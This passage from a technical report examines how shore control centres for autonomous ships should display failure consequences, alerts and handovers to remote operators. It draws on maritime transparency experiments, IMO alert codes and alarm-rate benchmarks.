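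*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* reports one of the more favourable experiments, in which people managed several uncrewed vehicles with an agent's help. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as intelligence reports. When the agent was more transparent, operators performed better and trusted it more, with no increase in workload or response time. Van de Merwe's navigators, by contrast, took longer when they could see the system's reasoning. The tasks and displays differed, so neither result shows how long explanations generally take to read.

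The table sets out where the main effects have appeared.

| Effect of showing more | Found by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Better understanding | van de Merwe and colleagues | Navigators interpreting automatic collision avoidance, including in complex traffic |
| Better performance | *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* | People managing several vehicles with an agent that was sometimes wrong |
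| Longer comprehension time | van de Merwe and colleagues | The display included the system's reasoning |
| Higher workload | Jose and colleagues | Four officers' own ratings; explanations seemed least necessary in simple encounters |
| More passive decisions | Madsen and colleagues | Students and navigators using explanatory layers in a simulator |
| Less acceptance of advice | Simon and colleagues | Projected consequences shown in highly critical maintenance decisions |

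The differences suggest that a display should change with the situation. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated vessels and reports that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. It proposes an interface that estimates the operator's condition, including workload, and uses that estimate to adjust what it explains and when.

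An adaptive interface would suit the findings on reading time, since it could give a busy operator a short message and a rested one the full reasoning. But if it assessed the operator wrongly, it could hide information they need. It would also add another automatic function whose behaviour they have to understand. A safer version would adapt only the explanation and always show who is in control, what has failed and how much time is left. Zhang and colleagues offer the adaptive interface as a framework that others still have to test.

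Tests under realistic pressure are rare. According to the description of a European Union project on trust in autonomous ships in CORDIS, the EU's research database, maritime evidence is scarce, particularly in high-risk conditions where people must respond in real time. The project plans to study how operators detect and respond to faulty automated decisions.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared operators who can see the consequences of a possible failure before it happens with operators who cannot. Supporters of advance warnings expect operators to use them to change their plans, so their case depends on this comparison.

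The maintenance experiments come closest, because the software predicted the condition of machinery and showed what might follow from a decision. But participants were scheduling repairs, not handling a ship approaching a channel. Van de Merwe's experiment suggests that navigators can absorb an explanation of what automation is doing without feeling overloaded, but the hazards were other vessels and shallow water, not a machinery failure. In the NTNU ferry experiment, warnings helped people take over in time, but the second boat was already seconds away.

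Given these results, it is reasonable to expect that operators would understand a well-designed forecast and perhaps become more cautious because of it. The results give little indication of whether operators would slow down or turn back while the ship still seems to be running well.

Getting used to warnings could be a bigger problem for operators than understanding them. If the last generator has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping in any hour, an operator who is warned every hour will see nothing happen 999 times out of 1,000. The warnings are correct, since they describe what a failure would do rather than predict one, but after a few months they may still feel like false alarms.

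A simulator experiment could test the immediate effect of showing operators the consequences of a failure. Each operator would supervise three ships, one of which would lose a generator 20 minutes before reaching a channel. Half of the operators would see only that the generator had failed. The others would also see that if the second generator failed in the channel, they would have four minutes to respond. The second generator would fail in only some runs, so that researchers could count unnecessary ship stops as well as prevented accidents.

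The experiment would need more people than most maritime studies have used. Suppose 50 percent of operators kept the ship safe without the forecast and 80 percent did with it. Researchers would then need about 39 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Each person could face only one surprise failure, because they would expect a second. To learn whether operators start to ignore the forecast, researchers would also have to follow them through weeks of ordinary watches in which the second generator keeps running.

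## How to show failure consequences on the operator's screen

Operators may stop reading a warning they see every hour, so a forecast of a failure's consequences should not always appear as an alert. A remote operations centre can split the information across three displays.

| Display | When it appears | What the operator learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing indication | All the time, without sound | What the worst-case failure would do to each ship now |
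| Alert | When that outlook gets worse, or when something fails | What has changed and how soon someone must act |
| Handover view | When someone has to take control | What the ship is doing, who controls it and what can still be done |

IMO's 2025 Code on Alerts and Indicators also distinguishes alerts from indicators, which show the condition of equipment. The standing indication is an indicator, so nobody has to acknowledge it.

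### The standing indication

For an operator watching several ships, the most useful number is probably how long they would have to respond after the worst-case failure. The table shows how this might look, using invented numbers.

| Ship | Worst-case failure now | Time to respond | Shortest time in the next two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Engine failure in the open ocean | Over 6 hours | Over 6 hours |
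| B | Blackout with a shore downwind | 35 minutes | 20 minutes, from 15:10 |
| C | Blackout on the way to a channel | 15 minutes | 4 minutes, from 14:37 |

If the operator needs six minutes to take over, the screen should highlight only ship C's four minutes. The chart could mark the same stretch of the route in red. A highlight tied to the takeover time would stay off for most of an ocean crossing, so operators would be more likely to notice it when it came on.

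Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* reproduces a control panel, proposed for a small ferry in Trondheim, that shows some of this information but not how a failure would affect the ferry. The left side lists the steps the software will carry out and the expected duration of each. In the example, 39 seconds remain until docking begins. The right side always offers emergency actions, such as stopping and holding position, or stopping and drifting to help someone in the water.

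The panel must also show something when the link fails. Porathe suggests running a copy of the ship's software ashore with the same data, to simulate the ship's decisions during a short outage. The simulation soon becomes unreliable. If the real ship is one knot slower than the simulated one, their positions differ by about 300 metres after ten minutes. The screen should therefore clearly label the position as simulated and show how old the last real data are.

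### Rules for alerts

Under the MASS Code, alerts should follow the principles of IMO's 2010 standard for bridge alert management, which has four priorities. An emergency alarm means immediate danger to people or the ship. An alarm calls for immediate attention and action. A warning calls for immediate attention to a condition that is not yet hazardous but may become so. A caution covers less serious conditions that are still out of the ordinary. Losing one of two generators well before the ship reaches a channel would normally be a warning.

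IMO adds alert principles for autonomous ships and their control centres (13.3). Where practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert, and designers should keep the number of alerts low, especially at high priority. An audible alert should lead the operator to the station for the function that raised it. There, the operator should be able to call up at least the cause of the alert and information that helps them decide what to do. Other stations may show the alert for information, but only the operator in charge of the task should be able to silence or acknowledge it. The master should receive alerts at all times.

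These principles work well for IMO's example, an alarm about a dangerous vessel, which appears at the station for collision avoidance. An alert about a generator failure is harder to place. The power system raises it, so the sound would direct attention to the engineer's station, but the navigator or master has to decide whether to enter the channel. One solution that keeps to one alert per situation is for the software that calculates consequences to raise the alert at the navigator's station, while the engineer's station shows the same alert with details of the machinery.

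A station that shows alerts for several ships should be able to group them by ship (13.4.2). IMO also recommends giving operators a way to judge which alert is most urgent. Sorting by response deadline would show this better than sorting by time of arrival. Suppose alerts arrive from three ships with deadlines of 20, 45 and 8 minutes, in that order, and each takes the operator six minutes. An operator who handles them in order of arrival finishes the third after 18 minutes, ten minutes too late, but could meet all three deadlines by starting with the nearest. If the nearest deadline were only five minutes away, no order would work, and a colleague or the ship would have to respond.

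The Code treats an abnormal condition on more than one ship as an alarm (13.4.4). This makes sense when a storm uses up the reserves of three ships, because all three may soon need the same operator. But the Code does not define "abnormal", so a minor software fault shared by two ships could also qualify, which would undermine the aim of having few high-priority alerts. Since an emergency alarm can limit the master to one ship (13.4.3), the alarm should also show who is taking over the master's other ships.

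### How many alerts one person can handle

The usual benchmark for alarm rates comes from factories and refineries. *Alarm Systems* (2024), usually called EEMUA 191, is the fourth edition of a guide from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users. According to the engineering company ABB, the guide recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes of a major upset. About 5 percent of alarms should be high priority, 15 percent medium and 80 percent low. At the steady-operation limit, an operator would get 48 alarms in an eight-hour watch, two or three of them high priority.

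Six ships that each raise one alert every half hour produce 12 an hour, twice the benchmark. If each alert takes five minutes to deal with, the operator spends the whole hour on them. Alerts also bunch together. If they arrive at random, there is a 63 percent chance the next one comes before the operator has finished with the last. At the benchmark rate of six an hour, the chance is still 39 percent.

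The benchmark may be unrealistically strict. Honeywell's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) questions whether plants can meet it, citing data showing an average of about five alarms every ten minutes. The Maritime Executive's *LR incessant shipboard alarms can be solved with clear safety benefits* (2026) gives a looser target from industries ashore of 30 alarms an hour, which fewer than half of the 11 ships in a recent study met. An operator overseeing six ships that each met this target could still get an alert every 20 seconds. A centre has to set its limit per operator, because a limit per ship allows the operator's load to grow as ships are added.

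Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) examined more than 40 million alarm-related events and found that most alarms had little operational value. Its *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* reports that one large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, although the ship's engineers had estimated 22. A small cargo ship has far less equipment than a cruise ship, so autonomous cargo ships may have far fewer alarms. But the engineers' estimate was so low that crews' own estimates may be unreliable for planning a control centre.

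A centre could use the consequences of a failure to set the priority of its existing alarms. For example, a hot bearing on one of two generators might be a caution in mid-ocean but a warning an hour before the ship enters a narrow channel. Adding separate consequence alerts to the existing alarms would make alarm overload worse.

Blackouts need a different remedy because they can cause alarm floods. *Lead process safety metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The Viking Sky's blackout set off about 1,000 in ten seconds. *Principles for alarm systems design* describes aggregated alarms, which combine several basic alarms into one. A single "blackout" alert could replace hundreds of messages about pumps and fans that have lost power, but it could also hide an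 unrelated fault, such as a fire detector that failed in the same minute. The software should therefore keep the basic alarms in a list and raise a separate alert for any that the blackout does not explain.

*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says operators should have time to carry out their response before the condition escalates. An alert that reaches a ship's operator too late for a response should therefore report what the ship is already doing. According to ABB, EEMUA is clear that a plant's management cannot hold an operator accountable for missing an alarm if it has not brought alarm rates down to a reasonable level. The same argument would apply to a master ashore who overlooked one message among hundreds.

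### Porathe's display for getting into the loop

Porathe's designs for the handover view start from the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the automation handed control to pilots who could not make sense of their displays. Porathe concludes that automation should never disengage and hand a vehicle to an unprepared person. It should always have a plan, begin to carry it out if necessary, and let the operator overrule it.

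The proposed display opens when the ship's software asks for help. It has to give the operator a quick picture of the situation, show how the software understands it and what it intends to do, and provide simple ways to intervene. Porathe's 2022 sketch uses the example of another vessel approaching from the port side that should give way but has not done so. It contains these elements:

- An icon in the top left corner shows the type of problem. Here it is a ship, drawn from the angle at which someone on the bridge would see it. Other icons stand for a mechanical failure or a navigation hazard.
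- A shrinking pie chart and a number show the time until the software acts, which is 36 seconds in the sketch.
- A weather symbol combines daylight, visibility, wind and current. Visibility matters because different collision rules apply in fog.
- A short text states the problem, then the relevant rule or checklist, then the action the ship is preparing. The operator can order that action at once.
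- A chart or camera view shows the situation. For a machinery fault, it could be a diagram of the system.
- The border is yellow for information, orange for a warning and red for an alarm.

The elements always appear in the same places, so operators can learn where to look. The countdown shows that the ship will act even if nobody answers or the link fails.

However, 36 seconds is enough only for someone who already understands the situation. Porathe intends the display for decisions one to ten minutes ahead and would leave more urgent ones to the software. If an operator needs six minutes to take over, the display would have to open at least six minutes before the ship acts.

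In the later alarm and handover concept, Porathe adds alternatives the operator can select with a click. On a ship in the Viking Sky's position, one option might be "Defer engine shutdown", with oil pressure and cylinder temperatures still on the screen. The operator would be accepting a risk to the engine and would need these readings to see if it was growing. If no alternative is suitable, the operator can take manual control.

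The handover view depends on a correct diagnosis. Porathe acknowledges that it will not open if the software has not noticed a problem, and that a wrong diagnosis will fill it with irrelevant information and waste time. In one of the four operating scenarios that Zhang and colleagues list, the operator responds manually to something only the operator has detected. Operators therefore need to be able to open the view themselves. It should also show some evidence for the diagnosis, such as the readings behind it, to give them a chance to notice a mistake.

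A ship's handover view has to include a moving picture of the wind, the current and the remaining room, because a stopped ship can still drift onto rocks. Remote operators of road vehicles have an easier task. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a process in which the vehicle alerts an operator while making itself safe, and the operator usually takes over once it has stopped.

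As far as the published papers show, nobody has tested Porathe's display on operators. The 2021 paper is desk research because pandemic restrictions prevented interviews and focus groups. The 2022 paper presents a first sketch for later testing. The design is carefully reasoned, but no results show that it shortens a takeover.

### The Trondheim control centre

Researchers at NTNU in Trondheim have gone further in building and testing a workplace. *Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy* (Veitch, Kaland and Alsos, 2021) describes how they designed a shore control centre for one operator. They held a workshop with six university staff, then watched remote air traffic controllers at work in Bodø and the safety host on a self-driving bus. The controllers switched on sound from the airport to hear aircraft engines, which suggests that sound from a ship could replace some of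 what its operator loses by moving ashore.

The team then discussed a 1:20 scale model with 13 people from fields such as spacecraft control rooms, autonomous cars and navigation. These discussions helped the team specify the room and equipment, but the full-size centre was still under construction, so nobody had used it to supervise a ship. In the later experiment at NTNU, 32 people supervised simulated ferries. It compared warnings, time limits and workloads, but not alternative screens.

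Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports that a newer workstation, Prometheus, went through seven design cycles. The workstation gives the camera view the most prominent place. Christensen and colleagues added screens for handovers and used them in their trials on the water, where a small vessel encountered a diver's flag. The upper screen showed the camera view, an alert banner and the software's explanation. The lower screen showed a map with the vessel's past and predicted path and the place where the software had detected the hazard.

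Of the five participants, three had never driven a boat and the other two had never driven one remotely. The researchers asked them to imagine being captains responsible for several ferries, and brought each to the workstation after the vessel had started its avoiding manoeuvre. All five recognised the hazard to some extent, took over safely and steered to the nearest dock.

Their comments are more useful than the success rate. They found the explanation too long to read while they had to act, and one message had about 50 words. People who watched the camera often missed the marks on the map, including the one that showed how long ago the software had detected the hazard. Several could not tell whether the vessel was already avoiding the flag or only suggesting that it should. They asked for the vessel's path and the hazard to appear on the camera picture.

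The participants came from inside the organisation and saw only one scenario at one knot, and the researchers did not compare the long text with a shorter one. The test therefore cannot show whether the proposed changes would solve these problems.

Uncertainty about who is in control can also come from the handover itself. On this vessel, the joystick starts with half its full effect, which then grows while the software's effect shrinks to nothing. If the software pushes the boat to port and the operator pushes equally hard to starboard, the boat still gets a net push to port for the first third of the transition. The screen needs to show this transition, because changing straight from "automatic" to "manual" would mislead the operator.

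Under the MASS Code's conditions for transferring control (18.2.5), two locations should never be able to control the ship at the same time, and both the centre and the ship should clearly show where control lies. A handover view could meet the second condition with a single line in a fixed position, such as "Control: ship's software" or "Control: station 3, Bergen".

An earlier design, from Jung's *Sailing with a Ghost Ship* (2017), included alarms for crossed thresholds, but the operator's main task was to give the ship a precise course rather than respond to failures. Jung designed a screen, a control panel and a course wheel for a semi-autonomous cargo ship at Rolls-Royce Marine, and tested them with sailors and an expert on autonomous ships.

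### Time, probability and uncertainty

A map is best for showing where a drifting ship would go, but the Trondheim participants overlooked important details on theirs. Text can explain the ship's planned actions if it is short, and numbers work well for deadlines.

Time is usually more useful than probability in the headline. An operator can compare "20 minutes" with the six minutes a takeover takes, but can't tell from "7 percent" when to start. But time alone can make two different situations look the same. Suppose two ships are each running on their last generator, and on either ship the operator would have 20 minutes to respond if its generator stopped. One generator is running normally and has a 0.1 percent chance of stopping in the next hour, while the other is overheating and has a 7 percent chance. The screen should rank the second ship higher and give the reason, "generator overheating",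 with the percentage available on request.

The display also has to distinguish exact times from estimates. The software decides when the ship will act, so the display can count down to that moment to the second. The time until the ship runs aground is an estimate, and showing it as "31:42" would make it look more precise than it is. If a ship could drift ashore in 30 to 60 minutes and anchoring takes 10 minutes, the response deadline is between 20 and 50 minutes away. The screen should show 20 minutes as the deadline and the full range on request.

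Operators who see the cautious figure of 20 minutes but repeatedly find that they had 50 may start to ignore it. Comparing forecasts with drift tests in open water would help a centre narrow the range, and showing operators the results would give them a reason to trust that range.

A general certainty score is less helpful. In Porathe's ferry design, the number 98 appears beside the planned manoeuvre as a kind of certainty index. An operator might take it to mean that the software has probably identified the other vessel correctly, that the vessel will probably hold its course, or that the manoeuvre probably follows the rules. The operator would need to check each of these differently. With a short phrase such as "current not measured", the operator knows what is uncertain and what to find out. Designers should test even these phrases before relying on them, because extra information about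 uncertainty cancelled the benefits of transparency in at least one experiment.

The screen should always show the ship's planned fallback and the last moment the operator can change it. That moment depends on the action. An operator can reverse a turn soon after it begins if there is enough room, but recovering an anchor once it is on the bottom may take many minutes. The screen should therefore show when the action will start and, if different, the deadline for cancelling it.

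### Rewriting "Generator 2 failure"

The following example is an illustration, not wording from an existing system. A ship with two generators loses the second at 14:12, when it is 25 minutes from a narrow channel. It needs four minutes to turn away, and its software allows one more as a margin. The ordinary alarm reads "Generator 2 failure". A consequence alert could read like this:

| Part of the alert | Text on the screen |
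|---|---|
| Headline | WARNING: One more generator failure would stop the ship |
| Still working | Generator 1, steering, anchors, link. Maximum speed 11 knots |
| Consequence | If generator 1 stops in the channel: no propulsion or steering, 4 minutes to anchor |
| Deadline | Decide by 14:32 (20 minutes) |
| Ship's plan | Turn away at 14:32 and hold position in the waiting area. Anchor there if power fails |
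| Option 1 | Turn away now. Drawback: longer delay |
| Option 2 | Order a tug, here by 14:27. Drawback: cost |
| Option 3 | Continue with the anchor ready. Drawback: no spare generator. Needs the master's approval |

The operator can open another page showing the cause, the temperature readings and the assumptions behind the four minutes. The waiting area has to be part of the voyage plan that the master approved before departure.

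The full message is longer than the one the Trondheim participants found too long. They had to act within moments, whereas this operator has 20 minutes. Still, an operator who is busy with another ship needs a shorter version. It could read, "One more generator failure would stop the ship. It turns away at 14:32 unless you choose otherwise." The rest would appear when the operator selects the ship.

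A centre can test the wording before anyone builds the software. It could show the message to operators for ten seconds, cover it, and ask what still works, what the ship will do at 14:32 and how to stop it. If many think the ship has already lost propulsion, the headline needs changing. This test would show whether operators understand the message, but not whether they would act on it during a real watch.

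The alert also has to change with the situation. If generator 1 starts to overheat at 14:20, the existing alert should become an alarm with a new headline, "Ship may lose all power before the channel". A second alert about the generator's temperature would leave the operator to work out how the two alerts are connected. The ship's plan would change from turning away at 14:32 to turning away in 60 seconds, and the option to continue would disappear.
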